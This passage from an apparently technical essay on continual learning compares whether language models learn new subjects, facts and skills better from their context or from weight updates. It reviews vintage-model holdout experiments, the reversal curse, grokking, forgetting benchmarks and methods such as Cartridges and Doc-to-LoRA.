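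Later stages of training can also leak knowledge. The researchers turned Talkie into a chatbot by having one Claude model judge its answers and another hold conversations with it, which they acknowledge shaped its behaviour anachronistically. In the linear algebra experiment, a judge trained on the subject could reward answers that happen to resemble it. It is safest to use the model from before this stage, or a judge with the same gap in its training.

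One general check is to compare how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this for several vintage models, measuring average loss in bits per byte. For TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, the loss rises 30%, from 1.235 to 1.604. It rises 41% for Talkie and only 19% for a model with an 1875 cutoff. A small rise may mean that later text got into the training data. But the models have different cutoffs, so they are tested on different texts, and language changes more in some periods than in others.

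Levine and colleagues ran a similar check using short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Events after 1930 were harder for Talkie to predict, but the increase in difficulty was most pronounced for the 1950s and 1960s. This pattern would appear if knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s had leaked into Talkie's training data, but also if the world had gradually become less like the one described in its books.

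An average over all later text can't show whether the training data included a few hundred pages about matrices. To check, the researcher should ask the model the test questions before giving it the book, and drop any it already answers correctly.

### The book and the questions

The book has to fit into the context. A port of the model, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, has a listed context of 2,048 tokens. At 500 tokens a page, that holds about four pages, while a 300-page textbook takes 150,000 tokens. Current models can read that much, but a holdout model would need extra training on long texts that also omit the subject.

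The frozen model should also have time to study before the test, as a human student would. It could spend millions of tokens working through the exercises and writing and correcting notes on each chapter. A poor score could then not be blamed on too little time with the book.

The questions should require the book's concepts but not appear in the book. Suppose the researcher asks whether a 3 × 3 matrix A of real numbers can satisfy A² = −I, where −I has −1 down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The book explains the determinant, a single number calculated from a matrix, and states that det(AB) = det(A) det(B). The determinant of A² is therefore det(A)², which can't be negative. But det(−I) = (−1)³ = −1, so the answer is no. For 2 × 2 matrices the answer is yes, because two quarter turns reverse every direction. A model that can explain why the two cases differ has done more than retrieve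 a sentence from the book.

It helps to give the same questions to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If that model also fails a question, the question is probably too hard for a model of that size, and the filtered model's failure is no sign that it couldn't learn the subject.

Another copy of the filtered model would then train on the same book and answer with an empty context. This copy may also fail, because ten passes through the book come to only 1.5 million tokens, compared with the 260 billion that Talkie read, and Byrnes thinks that a model needs to see a concept used properly many times in training. The researcher could repeat the test with one, ten and a hundred books to find out how many the model needs. A hundred such books have 15 million tokens, so the frozen copy would have to search them or rely on notes.

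Training often works better with extra exercises and rewordings of the material. If a modern model writes them, they will contain knowledge of linear algebra that isn't in the books. Either the filtered model has to write them itself, or the frozen arm should get them too.

The results would support Byrnes most strongly if models of several sizes could answer the questions after training on the books but not after reading them, even with good notes. If a model that only read the books did as well as the unfiltered twin, he would be wrong about at least this subject. If neither training nor reading worked, the experiment would give no reason to think that updating the weights during use would help.

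### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues ran a small test of this kind to see whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program in Python from examples in its context. They gave it several randomly chosen Python functions, then the description of a new one to write. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the researchers counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. This standard is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 63% of the problems (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

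Levine and colleagues tested pairs of models over roughly a thousandfold range of training compute. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, but the vintage model had read only text from before 1931, while the modern one had read web pages, some of which contain code. The vintage models did far worse, though they improved slowly and steadily as they got larger. The scores appear only in a plot whose scale ends at 25%, so even the modern models seem to have solved no more than about a quarter of the problems.

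All the correct programs from the vintage models were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

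The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since the model made the correct change in an unfamiliar notation. But many books from before 1931 contain the idea of undoing an addition by subtracting, so the model had to connect an old concept to new symbols. And with 100 attempts, a model that copies the example with small random changes might also produce the minus sign by chance. The score for a single attempt would help distinguish these explanations.

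The steady improvement with size weakly supports Alex's view, because it could continue for a long time without going beyond one-line programs. Talkie's context was also too short for a Python textbook, so it had to infer the rules from a few functions. That is a harder way to learn a language than Byrnes proposes, even though the programs it had to write were much easier than his questions.

Knowledge of computers explains only part of the gap between the twins. Old books have to be scanned, and a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Automatic error correction raised this to about 70%. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half of that knowledge gap.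 Whatever causes the remaining half may also cause some of Talkie's trouble with Python.

A later project, *talkie-1930-coder*, changed Talkie's weights. Its developer, ricdomolm, reports training the model on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software. The trained model fixed 4.48% of 446 real bugs from the SWE-bench Verified test, averaged over five runs. After the same training, the modern twin fixed 5.75% in three runs.

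The difference in scores is smaller than one might expect between a model trained on the web and one that started with almost no knowledge of computers. The margin of 0.69 points that ricdomolm gives for Talkie is the standard deviation across its runs. If the twin's margin of 1.04 points means the same thing, the models differ by about 1.9 standard errors, without accounting for chance in which bugs were chosen. Both scores are low, so they are weak evidence of whether the vintage model would keep up on harder work. Still, training taught it enough programming to repair some real programs.

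This result and the one-line programs don't show that changing weights succeeded where context failed. The model that changed its weights had 100,000 long examples, the frozen one had a few short functions, and they took different tests. A fair comparison would train one copy of Talkie on the same few functions that another copy reads, and test both on HumanEval. It could also use a longer context, since ricdomolm ran the retrained model with room for 32,768 tokens.

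### Two new programming languages

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tried to teach models two programming languages that were nearly absent from their training data, through both context and training. The languages were Gleam, whose first stable version appeared in March 2024, and MoonBit, whose compiler became available that December. The researchers translated existing programming exercises into both languages, including 227 hard ones. Four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, solved 59% to 89% of the hard exercises on the first attempt in Python and Java, but only 0% to about 1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

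The frozen models received two forms of help: the five most similar functions from a collection of real code, and summaries, chosen to suit the problem, from the language's official documentation. With the five examples, GPT-4o's score on the Gleam version of HumanEval rose from 7.6% to 15.5%.

In the other approach, the researchers trained models on the documentation and all the suitable code they could find, a total of 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. They trained for five passes over the data and stored the weight changes in a rank-16 LoRA adapter. This training worked better than anything they put in the context, and brought the models close to 15% on the hard exercises.

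They trained the base versions of the models, which continue text but don't reliably follow instructions, because this kind of training can make a chat model forget how to follow them. Afterwards they added the ability back by arithmetic:

θ_final = θ_trained + (θ_instruct − θ_base).

The term in brackets is the difference between the weights of the developer's own chat model and those of its base model. Adding this difference to the newly trained weights produced a model that could follow instructions and write the new language. The model solved more than 25% of the hard exercises.

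Changing the weights clearly worked in practice, and the result is probably relevant to a company with its own programming language. It is much weaker evidence for the separation claim, because the trained models saw millions of tokens of code, while the frozen ones saw only five functions or some summaries for each problem. Giagnorio and colleagues did not try giving a model a language's complete documentation, although Gleam's has only about 100,000 tokens and MoonBit's about 600,000, so either would fit in a million-token context. Their training and context experiments also started from different versions of the models, and in one case from different sizes.

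The languages are also less foreign than linear algebra would be to a model that had never seen it. One of the easier MoonBit exercises is to compute the volume of a cube, and the answer, `return l * l * l`, would be the same in Java. Most failures in the new languages were grammar errors, which made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as many as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. A programmer who moves from Rust to MoonBit has to learn new notation and some new habits, but already understands functions, loops and lists.

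Examples helped more often than documentation, in 15 of 24 comparisons, and reduced grammatical errors by about 15%, compared with 9% for documentation. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that models learn an unfamiliar grammar more easily from code than from descriptions of the grammar. A linear algebra holdout should therefore test different parts of the textbook separately. If a frozen model did as well with only the worked examples as with the whole book, it might be copying solution methods without using the explanations. Questions that go beyond the book would test whether it was.

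### New rules in a document

Tencent's benchmark *CL-bench* (2026) avoids retraining by having experts write new material. Each task requires the model to use a document containing knowledge that is very obscure or missing from the public internet. The tasks include applying an invented system of rules, following a procedure, reasoning in a specialised field, and finding a pattern in data. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,899 tasks and that the documents average 10,400 tokens, with a maximum of 65,000.

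The benchmark's designers checked for leaks by removing the documents. Without them, GPT-5.1, the best performer at the time, solved only 0.9% of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. The tasks therefore depend on the documents, and a frozen model that solves them has gained something from its context. A linear algebra experiment would need an equally good control.

But new information can be easy to use once a model has found it. An invented tax rule, for example, can be completely new and still consist of familiar ideas such as income, deadlines and percentages. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* sorted 17,502 of the tasks' requirements by where they came from. The task or its document stated 71.6% of them outright, and another 21.1% could be traced to patterns for checking an answer. Only 0.4% could not be derived from the context. A model that understands every requirement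 may still fail such a task because it overlooks one of them.

The same paper tried twelve methods for helping models learn from the documents and found that they gave limited gains over putting the whole document in the context. This is a little discouraging for people who expect better organisation of the context to make up for fixed weights, though a document of 10,000 tokens may not need much organising. The result doesn't show that training would do better, because *CL-bench* tests learning from context and has no arm that trains on the same documents. A researcher could add one fairly easily by training a separate adapter on each document and asking the same questions with the document removed.

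Such an experiment would still lack the long chains of new concepts that Byrnes cares about. To test those, experts could write documents in which each new idea depends on several earlier ones, and vary the length of the chain. If his argument about depth is right, a frozen model should do well on short chains and get suddenly or steadily worse as they lengthen, even when the documents have the same number of tokens. This test would be much cheaper than removing a subject from the training data, and it could be run on the best current models. The hard part would be inventing concepts that the models can't translate into ones they already have.

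### Relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more famous holdout, reported in the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He suggested training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Levine and colleagues mention that vintage models might make this test possible.

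The general relativity test is mainly a test of invention. Hassabis, as quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, groups it with the question of whether a system could have invented the game of Go, and thinks current systems are far from having that kind of "creative, inventive capability". The model isn't given a book on general relativity, so it might fail even though it could have learned the theory easily from a lecture, just as most physicists can learn the theory but very few could have discovered it.

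Success would also be ambiguous. The mathematics of curved space that Einstein needed already existed in 1911, and a model trained on the right books would have it in its weights. Einstein didn't know it well and had to learn it with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A frozen model that found general relativity by combining mathematics and physics from its training data would have done something extraordinary, but it might not have had to master an unfamiliar field from its context. The cutoff date alone also doesn't determine whether a model has seen the relevant work, much of which was in German. Talkie's training text is mostly English.

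The test doesn't compare updating systems with frozen ones either, because the model's only new experience is its own reasoning. An updating system could train on what it had written so far, but a physicist would have to check that nobody guided it. For example, a prompt that mentions gravity, acceleration and curved space together already reveals some of the hardest steps.

A small change would make it a test of learning. The researcher could train a model on text up to 1911, then give one copy Einstein's papers of 1915 and 1916 to read and train another copy on them. Physicists have spent more than a century working out the consequences of general relativity, so there are plenty of questions with known answers that the papers don't give.

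Some of these questions would show which theory the model was using. General relativity says that light passing the edge of a star of mass M and radius R bends by an angle of 4GM/c²R, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For the Sun this is about 1.75 seconds of arc, close to the figure in Einstein's 1916 paper. Einstein's 1911 theory gave half as much. For a star with twice the Sun's mass and half its radius, a model that had learned the new theory would answer about 7 seconds, and one still using the old theory would answer 3.5. A much harder question is how far from the center of a very compact star light can travel in a circle. The answer is 3GM/c², and to find it the model would have to solve Einstein's equations for the space around the star.

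TypewriterLM's cutoff of 1913 is close to the right date, but a model with seven billion weights might not be able to do this mathematics even with the theory in its training data. Training a second model of the same size on the same text plus many later books on relativity would show whether it could.

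## Learning and connecting a large body of new facts

Most companies would be satisfied with a model that knows thousands of ordinary facts about them and uses the right ones at the right time, which is a more modest goal than mastering a new science. Biderman and Lin founded Engram expecting that this would require storing the facts in the model's weights. But "knowing" a fact involves several abilities, and storing facts in weights works well for some of them and badly for others.

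Suppose the assistant at the water plant has learned from one document that pump 7 now shuts off at 40 bar instead of 50, and from another that pump 7 feeds line 3. Recall means answering "At what pressure does pump 7 shut off?" Reversal means naming pump 7 when someone asks which pump shuts off at 40 bar. The assistant has to combine the two facts to say at what pressure line 3 loses its supply, because neither document gives the answer. An engineer may also ask for a plan to test line 3 at 45 bar without mentioning the pump. A good assistant would warn her that the pump will shut off before the line reaches that pressure. Engram's argument depends mostly on this last ability, using a fact nobody mentioned, because the request gives a search of the notes so little to match.

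### The reversal curse

A model trained on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?" Researchers call this the reversal curse, and the training loss suggests a reason for it. For a sentence that gives a name and then a description, the loss is

L = −log p(name) − log p(description | name).

Training lowers L by making the description more likely after the name. The formula does not reward a higher p(name | description), which the reversed question needs. The reversed question is easier for a frozen model with the same sentence in its context. The description comes after the name, so the keys and values stored for the description can already include information about the name, and a question that repeats the description will match those keys.

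*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared training on facts with having them in context, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. The dataset was 3,600 one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as a director and her film. One copy of the model was trained on the dataset, and another had all of it in context. Each test question gave a description and asked which of four names fitted it. The copy with the dataset in context was right nearly every time. The trained copy scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names it had seen at the end of a training sentence, and the correct names had appeared only at the start.

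The gap was smaller on a richer dataset. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, so that "dogs are mammals" became something like "gruds are abmes". They wrote 2,200 short documents about this hierarchy. The trained model could reverse some of the facts, perhaps because other facts in the documents pointed to the same answer. The frozen model still did moderately better overall, even on simple rewordings. Its context held only an eighth of the documents, because longer contexts made its answers worse. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, neither copy could work out much else about that category.

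Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the dataset and write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training data. The newly trained model did about as well as the frozen one on the celebrities and in many cases better on the invented hierarchy. So a model can store a fact in its weights and use it in both directions, and the original failure came from training on one wording. But a frozen model had to make the inferences first. Training stored those inferences and made them easier to use later. That is valuable in a product, but it doesn't show that the weights had to change before the model could make the inferences.

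The remedy also scales poorly to combinations of facts. Writing out the reversals of 10,000 facts takes 10,000 more sentences, but the same facts form far too many pairs to write out. For Engram's purposes, a trained model should be able to combine two facts it has never seen combined.

### Combining facts in a single pass

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that a transformer can sometimes connect separate facts it learned in training. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random relations to other entities, making 40,000 basic facts. Two facts can form a chain. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The training data included all the basic facts and some of the chained ones. The model then had to complete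 other chains in one forward pass, without writing down the intermediate step.

After about 14,000 training steps the model knew over 99% of its training data but got at most 9.2% of the new chains right. Wang and colleagues kept training. After roughly 50 times as many steps, or more than a thousand passes through the data, it got nearly all of them right. This kind of late improvement is called grokking. When they traced the computation, they found that the early layers had learned to look up the first fact and the later layers the second, whereas before the model had apparently memorised each chain separately. It is a clear small example of weight updates forming something new, the possibility raised in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*

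The result is less encouraging for a company that wants to add new facts. The training data had 7.2 chained facts for every basic one, which is nearly 40% of the possible chains, since each basic fact can lead on to about 19 others. Wang and colleagues also kept 5% of the basic facts out of every chain. The model learned these facts individually but never combined them, even after two million training steps. Its later layers had stored only the facts that training had used as the second step of a chain. A fact about pump 7 that a model learns from one sentence is much like these held-out facts.

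This failure depends on the type of reasoning and the design of the network. The same kind of transformer did generalise to held-out facts when the task was to compare two entities rather than follow a chain. Wang and colleagues think a design that shared memory between layers would help with chains too. A language model can also write down "pump 7" and look up the second fact in its next forward pass, so a model that fails to combine facts internally may still combine them if it writes out the intermediate step.

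Wang and colleagues make their strongest case for storing facts in weights with a harder problem that requires searching through many possible combinations. A fully grokked transformer solved it almost perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts as text, failed badly with every style of prompt and with retrieval. But the small transformer had trained at great length on that kind of problem, and the two large models had not. The large models also predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought. It's an open question whether current reasoning models would still fail. A model that can run code would probably succeed, since a program to search a list of facts is easy to write. The experiment shows that, after very long training, a model can use facts stored in its weights to combine them quickly without writing out the steps, but it's poor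 evidence about what frozen models can do today.

### Eight methods on one model

Harrington and colleagues (July 2026) compared eight ways of updating the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the model's prompt and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE edits a written playbook. Four methods change all the weights: supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO. SDFT trains on new material while pulling the model towards its own earlier predictions. Cartridges compresses material into a small trained component, and In-place TTT makes temporary weight changes.

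The model goes through a series of stages and takes a test on every stage after each one. This gives a forgetting matrix, in which R_{i,j} is the score on stage j after learning stage i, and R_{0,j} is the score before any learning. With K stages, backward and forward transfer are

BWT = (1/(K−1)) Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

FWT = (1/(K−1)) Σ_{k=2}^{K} (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k}).

Backward transfer is the change in earlier skills by the end, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is how much the earlier stages helped with a stage the model had not yet studied. Normalised gain would mix these effects together. Here is an invented example with three stages:

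| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| After stage 1 | 60 | 25 | 30 |
| After stage 2 | 50 | 55 | 35 |
| After stage 3 | 45 | 40 | 60 |

The model lost 15 points on each of tests 1 and 2 after first learning them, so its backward transfer is −15. It had gained 5 points on each of tests 2 and 3 before studying them, so its forward transfer is 5.

In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting values. Cartridges and In-place TTT barely improved any score.

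This result seems to favor updating weights, and Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough in most of the settings they studied. But forgetting is easier to avoid in text than in weights. A developer could save the finance prompt before starting on biology and load it again for finance questions. GEPA kept revising a single prompt, so it could overwrite its own earlier work. The scoring also gave zero to any answer in the wrong format, so a prompt that had lost the formatting instructions for finance could score badly even if the model could still do the calculations.

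The Wikipedia experiment is closer to Engram's problem. Harrington and colleagues compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and extracted facts that had changed. Each of three stages had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing, plus 50 facts that stayed the same throughout. GEPA had the best scores on changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the third stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on changed facts without a similar drop on stable facts. With only 50 test facts, though, a score of 0.24 has a standard error of about six points.

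Much of the trade-off between learning changed facts and retaining stable ones came from the data. One of the "changed facts" was that São Paulo's twinned city is Buenos Aires, but São Paulo has many twinned cities, so an edit to the list doesn't replace one true answer with another. When Harrington and colleagues removed such cases and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores on stable facts no longer fell as the model learned changed ones. Models trained with SDPO and GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and SDFT didn't learn the changed facts, but they didn't get worse on the stable ones either. These results come from one random seed.

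Even the cleaned experiment is a weak test of what a model can store in its weights. The weight-changing methods made one pass through the 500 examples, in about 16 training steps. The 50 test facts are also listed separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, a model trained on question-and-answer pairs had no way to learn the answers it was tested on. GEPA had an advantage because its optimiser got its reward from the validation set. None of the eight arms retrieved the changed facts for a frozen model, although all 500 would take only 10,000 tokens at 20 tokens each.

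Harrington and colleagues' most suggestive evidence for updating weights comes from patterns too faint to write down as facts. The model read annual company reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 0.62, while GEPA's and ACE's got worse. Six years of reports come to about 37 million tokens, far too many to fit in a context, so weights ought to help with this kind of material. But each year had only 50 test reports. After the model had finished 2019, only one future year was left, and an accuracy of 0.62 on 50 reports is less than two standard errors above chance.

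### Training on a document while reading it

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested the most direct form of online learning on text. The model reads a document in chunks and takes a gradient descent step after each one, changing some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. To test whether the model could use these weights to answer questions about text no longer in its context, Saka compared it with a frozen model that had the whole document in context and a frozen model that had only the last 2,048 tokens. The updated model had been trained on the whole document but had only the same 2,048 tokens in context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3.8-27B.

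| Test | Whole document | End of document only | End only, after weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items planted in a text (RULER, 4,000 tokens) | 87 | 40 | 38 |
| Answering from a fact in a long text (BABILong, 16,000 tokens) | 67 | 23 | 23 |
| Sorting court cases by subject (SCOTUS) | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Checking statements against a contract (ContractNLI) | 69 | 61 | 60 |

Updating the weights recovered none of the accuracy lost by cutting the document. The same was true of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model with ordinary attention. It scored 84% on RULER with the whole text, 32% with only the end, and 31% with only the end after the updates.

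The updates did teach the models something. On a set of books, they reduced Qwen3-1.7B's loss from 3.093 to 2.922 per token, while giving the frozen model 32,000 tokens of context reduced it only to 3.091. Saka thinks the weights had picked up the books' vocabulary and style. Weight updates therefore worked better than a longer context here, but a model can learn an author's style without learning what happens in the book.

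Saka could store individual facts by training on them much harder. One step on a new fact had almost no effect. After 20 passes, Qwen3-4B could complete all 30 facts in their original wording but answered only half of the reworded questions correctly, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt. In a similar test of Qwen3.8-27B, the results depended heavily on the format of the question. In the plain question-and-answer layout used for training, the model answered 78% of reworded questions correctly, compared with 53% when the fact was in the prompt. With the usual chat formatting, it answered 30% correctly, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt.

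Storing facts this way also damaged the model. After 30 facts, Qwen3-4B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of this was because the model had stopped marking its answers as the test requires, but with more lenient scoring, its score still fell from 86% to 72%. The models had not been trained to make good use of their own weight changes, so Saka's result is strong evidence against simply taking gradient steps while reading, but weak evidence against methods that include such training.

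### Keeping facts over a series of updates

Later training can erase even a well-stored fact. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote batches of facts into models whose weights had been rounded to four bits. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so each value stands for a small range of unrounded values. Their method moves each weight only within its range, so rounding the weights again reproduces the released file exactly.

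After five further batches, a model had kept 19.3% of what it learned from the first. When each batch included a sample of the earlier material, a method called rehearsal, it kept 84.8%, which shows that forgetting depends on the training method. Even with rehearsal, a model that learned all 3,000 facts in sequence recalled 31.0% of them, compared with 61.2% for a model that trained on them all at once.

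A model can retain old facts well while getting worse at learning new ones. A separate run used an eight-billion-weight model and also re-rounded its weights at intervals to make room for more facts. The model kept at least 94% of what it learned from each earlier batch, but its recall of each new batch fell from 76.1% for the first to 37.6% for the last. Some of this drop may come from the narrow ranges in which the weights could move. The model's score on a test of common sense also fell by 13.7 points over the whole series.

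Rehearsal requires keeping the old documents, which a frozen model could also read. At 20 tokens each, 3,000 facts are 60,000 tokens. Given how well Gemini 1.5 Flash did with a full dataset in its context, a current frozen model would probably recall more than 61.2% of them. Tests therefore need to look for an advantage from training on collections too large to fit in the context, or in the compute used to answer each question.

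Liu and colleagues report a more promising result on combining facts. Their models chained facts learned in separate sentences at roughly twice the rate at which they chained facts of the same form from their original training. The small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained never did this with facts it had seen only individually. A pretrained language model may already have a mechanism for chaining facts, which the small transformer had to learn. But models with fewer than 27 billion weights stayed at chance level on written rules about how to use a software library, so learning a rule did not mean the model could follow it.

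### Documents as trained memory

Some methods turn a document into something between a note and a change of weights.

In test-time training, a system trains on the material it is about to use, such as a puzzle or, here, a document. Saka's method is the basic form of this. In-place TTT also changes some weights as it reads, but the developer first trains the whole model to benefit from those changes. According to Saka, methods like In-place TTT improved retrieval after tens of billions of tokens of this preparatory training. Harrington and colleagues trained In-place TTT for only 50 steps per stage, at most about 52 million tokens, which may help explain why it achieved so little in their comparison.

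Cartridges keep the model's weights frozen. In Harrington and colleagues' version, the model writes 8,192 practice questions and answers about a set of documents. Gradient descent then adjusts the keys and values of 2,048 imaginary tokens until the model makes nearly the same predictions with these in its cache as it would with the documents. The result works like a dense summary, stored as numbers instead of words. For Qwen3-8B it takes about 300 megabytes, more than three times the size of a rank-16 adapter covering all the model's layers.

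Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a second network in advance to read documents and output LoRA weights. When a new document arrives, this network produces an adapter for it in a forward pass, without further gradient descent. The language model can then use the adapter to answer questions about the document without having the document in its context.

These designs blur the distinction between frozen and updating systems. Cartridges use gradient descent without changing the model's weights, and Doc-to-LoRA changes the weights without using gradient descent on the new document. Some ordinary "frozen" models blur it further. Many recent Qwen models have layers that store a matrix S and update it after each token, using its key k and value v. If the layer should return v when given k, its squared error is ½‖Sk − v‖². One gradient step of size β changes S to

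S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ.

Those layers use this rule, with an added factor that lets old information fade. Such a model takes a step of gradient descent for every token it reads, but engineers call S a state instead of weights. Saka found that adding gradient steps reduced the loss of these models by less than 1%, compared with 5% to 8% for models with ordinary attention, and thinks the state already does most of what those steps would do.

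It is therefore more useful to ask what a system keeps after the task.

| Method | What changes | What it keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain test-time training, in Saka's tests | Some of the model's weights | Nothing, because the weights are reset for each document |
| In-place TTT | Weights in selected layers | Nothing from the document, though the preparatory training stays |
| Cartridges | Trained keys and values | A file that the same model can load again |
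| Doc-to-LoRA | An adapter | The adapter, for as long as someone stores it |
| Layers with a matrix state | The state S | Nothing once the context is cleared, unless the software saves S |

A saved Cartridge or adapter will help with recall, but a company with 10,000 documents might have one for each. To warn the engineer about her pressure test, the system would have to load both the one that covers pump 7 and the one that covers line 3, which is the retrieval problem again. A single adapter trained on all the documents would avoid this problem if it had enough capacity and the training taught the model to connect facts from different documents.

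### Facts that nobody mentions

*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) gives a good example of the ability Engram wants. A model may recall that the clothing company H&M has left Russia and still recommend its shops to someone looking for clothes in Moscow. The benchmark contains invented news of this kind about 1,000 entities, with about 55 million tokens of articles and other evidence. Its questions cover the news both directly and indirectly. A million-token context would hold less than 2% of that material, so a frozen system would have to search it or take notes.

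A search for the user's question might well miss the news about H&M. But the system could write a draft, then search for each company and place named in it before sending the answer. This would catch the mistake about Moscow. It wouldn't help if the missing fact should have suggested an option that the draft never considered, and such cases are probably the best tests of whether weights have an advantage.

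Storing a fact in a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it when the prompt doesn't mention it. Saka trained Qwen3-8B on the statement of a hidden rule about sets of three whole numbers, then asked it to judge new sets without mentioning the rule. The model could recite the rule perfectly, but its judgements were no better than chance. Saka then tried context distillation, in which the model judged many sets with the rule in its prompt and an adapter was trained on those judgements without the prompt. Across 100 games, with hidden rules from a set of 24, models trained this way averaged 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B scored 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. So a model can apply knowledge in its weights without being reminded of it, if it has been trained on examples of decisions that use that knowledge.

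All of these were simple rules about numbers, and each was tested on one type of decision. But a fact about a pump could matter to a test plan, a purchase order or a safety report, and a developer can't distil examples of every use. Training can also make a model bring up facts where they don't belong. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun et al.) found that newly learned text makes its key words more likely in unrelated answers, and that the size of the effect can be predicted from how unlikely the model found those words beforehand. Two techniques reduced unwanted effects by 50% to 95% while the model still learned the new material. A test of this ability should therefore include questions where the new fact is irrelevant. Otherwise, a model that mentions pump 7 in every answer would score well.

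*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which covers more of these cases than the other comparisons. It automatically builds questions from recent news, changes to open-source software and users' changing personal histories, and its developers can refresh it as the world changes. Some questions ask for a new fact or for one that has replaced an old belief. Others refer to something indirectly, require several facts together, or depend on a fact that is only implicitly relevant. The benchmark also tests whether a system recognises what it doesn't know. Retrieval and training methods shared systematic failures. That finding alone doesn't favour either kind of system, but because the categories are separate, researchers should be able to see whether a new training method gets better at recalling facts without getting better at using them.

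### Bad training or a limit of weights?

None of the four abilities has been shown to require changing weights. For recall, context is more reliable when the material fits, though weights are convenient when there is too much to read. Context is also better for reversal unless the developer adds reversed and reworded sentences to the training data. The best evidence for weights is in combining facts, where the grokked transformer solved a search problem that two large models failed with the facts in text. However, it needed extremely long training on similar problems, and frozen systems may be able to do better than the large models of 2024. For facts that nobody mentions, distillation has matched context on simple rules about numbers but has not clearly beaten it.

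Most of the failures of weight updates so far come from how people did the training. Rewriting the examples fixed the reversal curse, rehearsal prevented most forgetting, and distillation got the model to apply a rule that it could previously only recite. The transformer's inability to chain facts it learned individually is more serious, because it results from how the layers store information. But it affects only answers produced in a single pass, and a different design might remove it. Supporters of Engram's view can fairly say that its best version remains untested. The useful experiment would use a collection as large as 55 million tokens to compare a well-trained model, with rehearsal and distilled inferences, against a frozen model with strong retrieval that searches again after each draft.

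## Getting better at a job or skill through practice

A new employee can learn a company's facts from its documents, but Patel complained that months of corrections didn't make his podcast tools any better at the job. To test whether a system has this problem, a researcher needs a long run of related tasks with feedback after each one. Part of the job should also change partway through, because an employee who has learned the old price list has to stop using it when a new one arrives. Some people should do the same tasks, to show how much anyone could learn from them.

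People's improvement also slows with practice. Psychologists often describe this with a power law, in which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time per task by about the same proportion. If the first task takes 60 minutes and each doubling saves 20%, the second takes 48 minutes, the fourth 38, the 32nd about 20 and the 64th about 16. Someone who watched only tasks 32 to 40 might think the person had stopped learning. So if an AI's learning curve looks flat after 40 tasks, a researcher can't call that a limit of AI without knowing what people's curves look like at the same point.

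### Six simulated jobs

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues at Berkeley, Snorkel AI and Wisconsin released in June 2026, has most of these features. It contains six sequences with 301 problems in total. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence to check that it was realistic and that experience should improve results.

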